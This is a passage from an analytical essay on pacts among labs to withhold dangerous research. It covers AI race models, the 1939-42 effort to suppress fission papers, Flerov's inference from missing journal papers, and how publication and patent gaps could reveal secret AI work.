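The main problem with reciprocity is that retaliating in kind makes little sense. If A and B agree to withhold dangerous results and A publishes anyway, B would have to respond by publishing dangerous results of its own, which would hurt B and everyone else as well as A. If A expects B to hold back, the threat won't deter A. B could threaten something else, such as excluding A from joint projects, but then the pact depends on how much A values those projects. The parties also can't start again after a punishment, as a cartel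 does, because publication is permanent.

Even instant detection doesn't deter players who care too little about future rounds. With d equal to 1 and the original payoffs, the threat works only if the discount factor is at least 0.5. A start-up that thinks it will probably close before the next round has a lower discount factor, as does a researcher who is about to leave the field and wants recognition first.

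A pact to withhold research is more likely to fail when more labs could publish, because a single publisher can defeat it. If 20 labs each have an independent 2 per cent chance of publishing in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 33 per cent. The pact therefore depends on persuading every possible publisher beforehand, as the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade Enrico Fermi in 1939.

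A lab can't persuade others by example to withhold research, because it gets no credit for withholding its own. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that companies can verify each other's good conduct only if it comes with the right kind of signal, and that one way to judge a signal is by how easy it is to fake.

### When seeing more makes a race more dangerous

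Models of technology races show that information about a rival can do harm as well as good. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The enmity e measures how much the teams mind losing. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when e = 0, it doesn't care who wins.

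The model compares teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give the following chances of disaster for a race between two teams.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, capability matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivals, capability matters little (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

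Total ignorance is safest in both rows. Between bitter rivals, public knowledge is the most dangerous, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. When each team knows only its own capability, the teams that take large risks are mostly weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information", but in the second row, where enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

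In that model the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome. Their decisiveness parameter, m, measures how reliably a small lead leads to a win. When m is low, cutting safety improves a state's chances only slightly, so even states that know they are close have less reason to cut it. States that learn they are far apart also compete less. In the example they plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. They associate low decisiveness with early or novel research and high decisiveness with the last stage of a race.

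Emery-Xu and colleagues include a historical example in which hidden information made things worse. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 it had over 1,000. Credible figures from Moscow might have prevented the race. Secrecy had the opposite effect in South Africa, which assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race, partly because its rivals did not know how far it had got. The researchers picked the cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right.

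Neither race model includes a pact, which limits what we can learn from them about monitoring one. The players race once, so they can't use what they learn to reward restraint or punish cheating. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder for the teams to build trust when they need an agreement.

To keep a pact going, B needs to know whether A has broken it, whereas the damage in the race models comes from learning how capable A is. An inspector who searched A's computers would learn both. If A and B are close rivals near the end of a race, they would do better with an inspector who tells each side only whether the other has complied.

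### Exchanging knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain that combines a pact to share with a pact to abstain. Two states pursue what the paper calls transformative AI, a breakthrough that gives a lasting benefit to whichever state reaches it first and does lasting harm to the other. Neither knows how much research it will take. Discoveries come at random, each is useful in itself, and research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the state that is behind stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks its promise, both race for transformative AI.

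The leader is then sure to win, and the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. When the everyday benefits of AI are large and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high, the bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three or more ahead no longer sees enough of a threat to keep sharing.

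In the basic version each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager then take away one side's view at a time.

In the first case, the laggard can do research in secret. The leader can't see the research, but it would notice if the laggard made extensive use of discoveries it shouldn't have, or caused an accident. The bargain sometimes fails in this case, but it can survive when the breakthrough is many rounds away, or when accidents are very likely or costly, because the laggard then stands to lose more from secret research than it can expect to gain. In the formula above, the temptation T − R falls to zero, and so does the required detection probability.

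In the other version, the laggard can't see whether the leader has discovered anything. A promise to share each new discovery is then useless, because the leader could claim to have found nothing. The states agree instead that the leader will hand over one discovery at fixed intervals, whether or not it has found anything new, so the laggard can detect a breach by a missed delivery. The drawback, which Green and Porter described, is that the bargain can end even though nobody cheated. An honest leader may have a run of bad luck until it has nothing left to hand over that the laggard doesn't already know.

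Labs could use the fixed schedule in a pact to share research. It would guarantee a minimum flow of results, but A could still deliver its least important findings on time and keep the best one. This would matter more between two labs that both still hope to win than it does in the model, where the laggard has already given up on the final breakthrough.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology succeeds. With payments alone, the leader keeps pulling ahead until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader may then have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this won't accept the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

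These results are limited evidence about monitoring. Each version of the model hides either the laggard's research from the leader or the leader's discoveries from the laggard, whereas a model of two secretive labs would have to hide both. Stafford and Trager also assume that large-scale cheating would probably be visible through hiring and purchases, and say that some ability to detect it will often be necessary in practice.

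The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been cited as a historical example of reciprocity. Under it, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. How much the exchange contributed to this gap is uncertain. The historian Dane Swango denies that the United States saw the treaty as such a bargain, and some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons. The non-nuclear states also had to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the treaty doesn't show that such a bargain can work without monitoring.

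## The attempt to hold back nuclear fission papers, 1939 to 1942

In 1939, physicists spent about two months trying by letter and telegram to arrange a pact to withhold papers on nuclear fission. They had no treaty and no inspectors. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reconstructed the attempt from private papers and interviews. Because many of the letters survive and the secret work later became public, historians can compare what each laboratory believed about the others with what the others were doing.

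In January 1939, news reached New York from Europe that a uranium nucleus can split and release energy when a neutron hits it. Nobody yet knew whether the split also releases new neutrons. If it releases enough, they can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible.

### Szilard's secret patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. He patented his ideas in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret, which recorded his claim without revealing them to other physicists. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other.

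Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought Leo Szilard's chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind then. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

By December 1938 Szilard had given up, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Five weeks later, after hearing about fission, he sent a telegram to reinstate it.

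### From Szilard's letter to the French refusal

Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived from Italy, was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York. Szilard sent word to him that fission work should be secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard describes going with a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to ask why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

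About this time, Szilard learned of a telegram to a visitor at Columbia which said that the experiments of Frédéric Joliot, a physicist in Paris, were secret. He assumed that Joliot was working on fission. Joliot was by then, but the telegram was poor evidence of it, because he had begun his fission experiments only in late January, after the visitor left Paris. Weart could not establish what the telegram was about. Scientists had always kept unfinished work quiet so that nobody could beat them to the result.

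On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists in New York had discussed holding papers back and asking British and French colleagues to do the same. He said that they had made no decision and that he would send a cable if they made one. He later remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons, but their letters show that he was much more tentative.

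Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot too. He said he was trying to understand fission, as he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked Joliot to help another Italian refugee. He didn't mention secrecy. Joliot had now heard from Szilard, a refugee with no job, that the Americans might withhold their results, and from Fermi, who was in charge of the experiments, that he had competition. No cable came. Joliot's collaborator Lew Kowarski recalled that the team thought the Americans had probably abandoned the idea. In mid-March the team reported in print that fission releases neutrons.

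Fermi overestimated the competition. Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment, which needed a powerful radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. The two groups could have kept the result secret between them, but each thought it had many rivals.

The Columbia physicists had seen the neutrons too. They sent two papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he said he would accept the majority's view. The group asked the journal to delay printing. When they learned of the French paper, Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission,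 which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

While Pegram hesitated, Szilard and his friends made the French a concrete offer. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, telegraphed his friend Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot. Weisskopf proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, but that the journals delay printing them until they were certain no harm would follow. Meanwhile, the manuscripts would go to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

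Under this plan, the journal would record who had sent a result first, so nobody would lose priority by waiting, and members could still build on each other's work. It combined a pact to withhold results from the public with a pact to share them among members. The plan won a good deal of support. Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, replied that *Nature* and the Royal Society would probably cooperate. Niels Bohr agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers.

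The French cabled around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. Szilard tried once more, and Joliot answered that he favored publishing now.

### Why the French refused

According to Weart, who relies partly on what the French team remembered years later, the team could scarcely believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community were promoting it. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made it more plausible to them. If they kept quiet and others did not, they would lose the credit, and perhaps also the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They thought power stations were much closer than bombs. Joliot also disliked secrecy on principle. Even if every laboratory complied, the team doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany and the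 Soviet Union.

Joliot gave fewer reasons in his letter of 19 April than his colleagues later did. He accepted an agreement in principle but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to work on the question. He added that scientific publications and newspapers had already explained how fission might release energy, and said that these were his only reasons. He may have left out the less flattering ones about credit and money, or his colleagues may have added them with hindsight. Both accounts mention doubt about other laboratories.

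A false alarm strengthened that doubt. The Carnegie group had seen neutrons that uranium gives off some seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Science Service, an American news agency, reported this on 24 February. In March it wrongly described the French discovery as confirming the Carnegie one. The French, who had probably seen that second report, concluded that the most important facts were already leaking in America. Szilard cabled that the Carnegie result was harmless and that the group had since promised to cooperate, but Joliot didn't change his mind.

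There may have been another false alarm at Columbia. According to Szilard, Pegram later told him that Rabi had visited the University of Illinois and found that a physicist there, Maurice Goldhaber, knew about the Columbia results. Rabi took this as a sign that the secret was out, and Pegram decided to publish. In fact, Szilard had told Goldhaber himself, under a promise of secrecy. This can't be the whole explanation for the decision, because Szilard told Joliot in his last cable that the French refusal had prompted it. But the account shows how easily members of a secret pact can mistake authorised sharing for a leak.

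The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April. A week later *Nature* printed a French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the French paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is, and it convinced many physicists that one was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences. A pact might only have delayed these responses, since other laboratories could have counted the neutrons eventually, but even a few months' delay would have been valuable in 1939.

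### Would silence have brought Joliot round?

Szilard had argued in March that Columbia should keep withholding its results no matter what the French did. He thought Joliot would then have to give in, because "we would know his results and he would not know our results." The table shows what each side would know and who would get the credit, leaving aside any private exchange of manuscripts.

| | Joliot withholds | Joliot publishes |
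|---|---|---|
| Columbia withholds | Each side knows only its own results | Columbia knows both sets of results and Joliot only his own, but Joliot gets the credit |
| Columbia publishes | Joliot knows both sets and Columbia only its own, but Columbia gets the credit | Each side knows both sets, and the first to publish gets the credit |

If each side cared only about knowing more than the other, each would do better to withhold regardless of what the other did, and the pact would need no monitoring or punishment. But this isn't reciprocity, because Szilard wanted Columbia to stay silent even after Joliot had published. Joliot's decision whether to publish could not affect Columbia's silence, so that silence gave him no reason to hold back.

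The members could punish a laboratory that published by no longer sending it their manuscripts, which would put nothing dangerous in print. Szilard's argument therefore supports reciprocity as long as the members really share their results in private. But each member would also have a reason to cheat by keeping back its best manuscript. It would still see the others' results without revealing its own, and the others would probably not find out.

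Szilard also did not account for scientists' desire for credit. Joliot wanted to be first, and perhaps needed to be in order to raise money, so withholding at Columbia was as much an opportunity for him as a threat. Eugene Wigner, who was helping Szilard, saw the same problem and warned the British physicist Paul Dirac that American scientists might lose out if they alone withheld their results.

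Knowing more than Joliot also did not help Szilard with his real aim, which was to keep the results from Germany. Columbia, withholding alone, could protect only what the French would not soon find and publish themselves, which was very little in the case of the number of neutrons. If Columbia had continued to withhold its results in April, the French would still have published their estimate a week later.

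### Why the 1940 scheme worked better

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union kept publishing almost as before. Szilard tried to persuade the American government to act on secrecy. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who withheld papers, since they were giving up a chance to make a name for themselves. In April 1940 an admiral told him that the physicists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

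Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and carbon. Tate (1940), the journal's editor, confirmed that he had forwarded it for publication, which gave Szilard a dated record. Szilard also used the paper to put pressure on Washington. He planned to publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action of its own. Albert Einstein, who was helping him, wrote in March that the work would appear in print unless someone stopped it. The threat was at least partly a bluff, since Szilard had already asked Tate to delay the paper.

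Several other important results stayed out of print that spring because someone intervened in time. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. This mattered because a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but he withheld it after Pegram asked him to. Szilard also persuaded Anderson to hold back a doctoral thesis on uranium that was already in proof. In May, Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner didn't realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official scheme existed,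 and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

This arrangement depended on Szilard hearing about a paper before it appeared. In June he missed one by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, which reported the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. They had not noticed that their work was related to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

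Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already started a more systematic effort. As a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, he got himself made chairman of a subcommittee on uranium publications. He wrote to the editors of scientific journals and asked them to send him any fission-related paper before printing it. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the sensitive ones only to a limited group. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement.

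Breit's plan largely repeated Weisskopf's proposal, including private circulation and protection for priority, but circumstances had changed. German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. The other countries doing the most advanced work had stopped publishing, so American physicists had much less reason to fear that a foreign rival would publish first. Breit also wrote as chairman of a committee of the national academy, whereas the French had taken the 1939 offer for a private venture by two refugees.

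The scheme also required less of each scientist. In 1939 every laboratory had to trust every other, and any of them could ruin the pact by sending a paper to a journal. Breit needed only a few editors to agree, and they could stop a paper before it did any damage. The committee could also catch papers like McMillan and Abelson's, whose authors did not know there was anything to withhold.

The carbon figure was probably the most valuable of the withheld results. Later in 1940 German scientists made their own measurements and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is a guess, but a published figure would have given the Germans a reason to check theirs. Szilard's argument for withholding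 results unilaterally holds up in this case because the Germans did not find the correct figure themselves, though Columbia could not have known that they would make this mistake. Withholding the figure also misled the British, who regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

### What Flerov noticed

Breit's committee kept the contents of the papers secret, but anyone who read the journals could see that the papers had stopped. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, acted on this. He had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron hitting it. Most Soviet nuclear research ended with the German invasion of June 1941, and Flerov went to train as an engineer for work on bombers. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he got permission to give a seminar calling for the research to resume, then sent his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov,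 pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. Kurchatov did not reply.

Flerov then noticed that American journals were publishing no new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. A 1995 article in The New York Review of Books about the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* says that the missing papers made Flerov even more determined. He had wanted a Soviet programme before he looked at the journals, so he was not a neutral reader of the evidence.

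The popular account that Flerov's letter started the Soviet bomb project doesn't fit the dates very well, and Soviet spies had supplied much better evidence six months before the letter. The Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) gives a version of the popular account, in which Flerov urged Stalin to set up a programme and Stalin promptly did.

In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway says that a Soviet agent got this report to Moscow by October 1941, and that nobody there acted on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the intelligence services, thought the information from this group of spies was suspiciously good. Later, news of German work on a bomb reached Stalin by another route.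 On 28 September 1942 he signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

The best case that Flerov's letters had an effect comes from Дьяков and Гуревич (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history published by the institute where he had worked. They report that one letter reached Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of science for the wartime government. Kaftanov had visited the Berlin laboratory that discovered fission and knew what the letter was about. The government took its first decisions in May 1942, a month after Flerov wrote to Stalin, and in June a commission recalled him from the army. But the effect of his letters can't be separated from that of the intelligence by timing alone. Serious work also began only in the spring of 1943.

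Other historians put more weight on the spies. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit secret reports about British and American work with reviving the Kremlin's interest in its nuclear scientists. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), describes a "bitter dispute" in Russia over how much of the bomb was due to scientists and how much to intelligence, so admirers of either have a motive to exaggerate. Flerov's letters probably got him out of the army and may have helped draw official attention to the subject. There is little evidence that they influenced Stalin, who may never have seen the one addressed to him.

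The missing papers could have been most useful as a check on the spies' reports. Beria feared that the British were feeding him false documents, and a forger in London could not easily have kept fission papers out of American journals. But officials kept the intelligence from the scientists they consulted, which made it hard for anyone to compare the reports with the gap in the journals.

### Why this silence was readable

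Flerov's inference worked because he knew that journals had previously published a lot on fission. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery during 1939, covers newspapers, magazines and radio as well as scientists. Soviet physicists followed the foreign work closely. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* based a proposal for military use of atomic energy on recent research papers, most of them published abroad.

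When a field produces papers steadily, a gap soon becomes hard to attribute to chance. If fission papers had appeared at random at an average of two a month, a given three-month period would have passed without one about once in 400 times. In a field that produced two papers a year, a three-month gap would not be unusual.

The authors were also well known. Fermi had won a Nobel Prize, and physicists everywhere knew which laboratories worked on fission, so a reader could ask what particular people were now doing. If the papers had come from scattered authors who each published once and moved on, nobody would have noticed when the papers stopped.

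Open publication on uranium stopped abruptly. Дьяков and Гуревич date this to the middle of 1940, when Breit's committee took over. Interest in a subject usually fades over years, as researchers finish their work and move on, so when many laboratories stop publishing within weeks, something has probably happened to all of them at once.

Fission papers could disappear from journals without there being a secret bomb project. Soviet nuclear physicists also stopped publishing in 1941, mostly because they had moved to other war work. An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals that winter would have inferred a secret programme that did not yet exist. Flerov was right to think the missing papers made a secret project more likely, but he could not rule out that the physicists had just moved to other work.

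He also could not learn from the gap what the Americans had found, such as that carbon works as a moderator or that reactors make plutonium. The spies' reports and some of the work that physicists had published before the silence began were much more informative. Holloway says that Soviet physicists based their calculation of how much uranium a bomb needs on a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, who had wondered whether to publish it.

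Breit's committee tried to hide fission results, but a reader who counted papers could still learn that such results existed. The committee could have made the gap in publication harder to notice by letting more papers through, or by asking well-known physicists to keep publishing something harmless. But writing harmless papers would have taken time from people needed for the secret work, and each extra paper might have revealed something.

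## Gaps in the record of papers and patents

Georgy Flerov noticed the missing fission papers because he was already following the subject. An analyst with a database of publications can search for such gaps across hundreds of research groups at once. The method suits groups that used to publish often and then stopped. Few AI companies fit that description, and patents appear too late, if at all, to make up for the missing papers.

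### How to look for missing papers

An analyst picks a group and a topic, such as one university's work on enriching uranium, and counts the group's papers on that topic in each of the last several years. The yearly average is the expected rate. If the group later publishes much less, the analyst works out how often such a drop would happen by chance.

If papers appear at random and independently, at an average of λ a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. A group that averages four papers a year has a 1.8 per cent chance of publishing none in a given year. For a group that averages one, the chance is 37 per cent, so a year without papers from that group means very little.

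| Average papers a year | Chance of none in six months | Chance of none in a year | Chance of none in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 1.8% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1.8 per cent, an analyst who watches 500 groups of this kind will see about nine fall silent by chance every year. If five of the 500 have also stopped publishing because they moved to secret work, the analyst has a list of about 14 silent groups, of which only about a third are working in secret. Waiting a second year would rule out almost all the groups that fell silent by chance, but by then the secret projects would be two years old.

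Papers also come in bunches, because one project often produces several. If the group's four papers a year come from two projects with two papers each, the group has a silent year whenever no project finishes, which happens 14 per cent of the time. The analyst's list would then include about 68 innocent groups, rather than the nine expected from the simple formula.

Partial withholding is even harder to detect. A group that would average four papers a year but withholds one each year will publish an average of three. But a group that averages four and withholds nothing will still publish three or fewer in 43 per cent of years, so the analyst could take a long time to notice the withholding.

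Once a gap looks too large for chance, the analyst has to rule out ordinary causes. Staff moves are the easiest to check, because an author search will show whether the same people are publishing the same kind of work elsewhere. If they have stayed and now publish on another subject, they may have lost interest in the old one, although a scientist with a secret project might do the same as cover. Slow review can also cause a gap. If a journal starts taking six months longer to review papers, the group's papers stop for six months and then resume at the old rate. Preprints and conference programmes can reveal such a delay before publication resumes.

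The most suspicious case is when several groups stop publishing on one topic while their members keep their jobs and publish nothing else. If three groups average four papers a year each and are independent, the chance that all three publish nothing in a given year is about six in a million. But they may not be independent, because the end of a grant programme or a war could stop all three at once, as war did to Soviet nuclear physicists in 1941.

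### Searching papers for nuclear work

Analysts who look for nuclear weapons programmes have long read scientific papers, but they mostly study published papers rather than look for missing ones. Dunlavy, Bisila and colleagues (2020), at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describe analysts who monitor technical publications with complex word searches, which experts on the nuclear fuel cycle define and refine over time. Regine Schuler, an analyst at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told a meeting covered by Exchange Monitor that the agency extracts authors, titles and affiliations from technical papers. Its software then looks for clusters of links, which can show which countries are doing nuclear work, with what material and with whom.

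Researchers have tried the same approach on particular countries. *The Promise and Prejudice of Big Data in Intelligence Community* (2016) describes a project in which Adam Stulberg and colleagues searched academic journals for words such as "plutonium" and "uranium" to study nuclear physicists and engineers in Pakistan and Iran. They wanted to understand the role of tacit knowledge, the practical skill scientists pick up by working together and rarely write down. *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment* (Kas, Khadka and colleagues, 2012) uses scientific networks to compare countries' capabilities and trace the relations between them.

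In *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications*, Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2024) tried to predict from papers whether a research body will acquire or develop a nuclear technology. They say that detection usually comes after the fact. The evidence is sparse and incomplete, it has no labels linking papers to the activities behind them, and simultaneous activities can make it harder to interpret.

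The choice of data can also exclude the people an analyst most wants to find. *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (2023) describes a forecasting project that began with a sample of 531,000 publications from 2015 to 2021 in Web of Science, a large database. The researchers selected nuclear papers with a list of 51 keywords and phrases, then kept only authors with at least 20 papers in the database over that period, which left about 6,700 people. This threshold is sensible for forecasting, because a model can learn little from an author with three papers, but it would exclude a physicist who published four papers a year from 2015 to 2018 and then moved to a secret laboratory, since that physicist would have only 16. The threshold for the project's second dataset, from Scopus, was 15 papers, so the same physicist would have been included.

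It is hard to measure how often a method misses a secret programme or falsely detects one, because researchers would need many past programmes with known starting dates, and there are only a few. A model that accurately predicts next year's open papers may still be poor at detecting unpublished work. Searches of papers and patents can find a country whose scientists are publishing as they learn a sensitive technology, which is often how a programme begins, but they are less useful once the scientists have been told to stop publishing.

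### Why silence says little about AI companies

For many AI companies, an analyst can't detect a drop in publishing because the expected rate is already zero. More than half of the highly valued start-ups in John Ioannidis's study had never led a paper or preprint. The study left out technical reports and blog posts, and if a lab switches to these from conference papers, an analyst who counts only papers will think it has stopped publishing.

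The companies that did publish now publish less, for commercial reasons. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, big technology companies spent a decade attracting academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT set off a commercial race, the top firms began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. An analyst who used the earlier publication rate as a baseline would see gaps across the industry.

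The six-month embargo that Google DeepMind reportedly placed on "strategic" papers would leave a different trace. If every paper eventually came out, there would be a single six-month gap when the policy began, after which papers would appear at the usual rate, each six months late. For a topic on which the company published four papers a year, a six-month gap would have a 14 per cent chance of occurring even without an embargo. If some papers never came out, the publication rate would fall permanently.

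Companies also disclose less about the models they sell. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores leading developers out of 100 on how much they reveal. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, said that the industry was withholding key information. Part of the fall may be because the researchers changed some of the questions and added new companies. The index also covers released models rather than unpublished research. It is still good evidence that withholding information has become common, which makes any one company's silence less informative.

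How much an analyst can infer from a group's silence depends on how often groups without a secret project also stop publishing. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a group has a secret project, and that groups with one stop publishing on the topic 90 per cent of the time. If productive groups without one go silent only 2 per cent of the time, in a field like fission physics in 1940, silence raises the suspicion to 83 per cent. If AI companies without one are silent 60 per cent of the time, silence raises it only to 14 per cent, which makes it an indicator barely worth collecting in AI.

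A gap in one subject can be more useful than a general silence, because commercial secrecy and slow legal review are less convincing explanations when a lab keeps publishing on everything else. But a narrow subject produces few papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or about one in eight. At that rate, a lab with eight papers a year would average one on safety and publish none in 37 per cent of years. Only the largest labs publish enough for an analyst to follow them subject by subject.

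Even a clear gap may have two opposite explanations. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish nothing on cryptography in 2027, they may have kept to their reported pause in AI work on the subject, or they may have continued the work in secret.

### Patents appear late, and some never appear

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for disclosure. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains that the application must describe the invention in enough detail for a person with ordinary skill in the field to make and use it. This makes patents a promising source for analysts, since a company that never publishes papers may still want the monopoly.

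Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the earliest filing date. Suppose lab A finds its cheap training method in March 2026. In April it files a provisional application, an American placeholder that secures the date, lasts a year and stays unpublished. It files the full application in April 2027, which the patent office publishes in about October 2027. Until then, lab B can't tell from the patent record whether A has filed. If A withdraws the application in time, the patent office never publishes it.

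The same delay applies to changes in behaviour. In December 2026 an analyst can see few patent applications first filed after June 2025. If A stopped filing that December, the gap would not begin to show until mid-2028.

American law also lets an applicant ask the patent office not to publish an application. The applicant must ask when filing and certify that it has not applied, and will not apply, to patent the same invention in a country that publishes applications after 18 months. If it later applies in such a country, it must tell the American office within 45 days. A worldwide company gives up a lot by making this request, because it forgoes patents everywhere else. The application stays confidential unless the office grants the patent, which then reveals the invention and the filing date.

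A missing patent application has even more possible explanations than a missing paper. An organization may have found nothing or decided not to file. It may have filed within the last 18 months, withdrawn the application or asked for confidentiality. Or the government may have ordered the invention kept secret.

### Secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the American patent office screens applications for anything that might endanger national security and sends any it flags to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would be harmful, the office issues a secrecy order. The inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention must then keep it secret or risk a fine, prison and loss of the patent. The office does not publish the application or grant the patent while the order lasts. Orders run for a year in peacetime, but the agencies can renew them indefinitely.

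The list of subjects that prompt a review is classified. According to Nestor, the most recent readable version dates from 1971 and covers chemical weapons, but also solar generators, inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare. When researchers asked for later lists, the government released them almost entirely blacked out. So neither an AI company nor its rivals can check whether the company's method is on the list.

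The number of secrecy orders is public, although counts of secrets usually are not. The figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the US patent office's counts by fiscal year, ending in September. A "John Doe" order is a secrecy order imposed on a private inventor.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In effect at year's end | New "John Doe" orders |
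|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |

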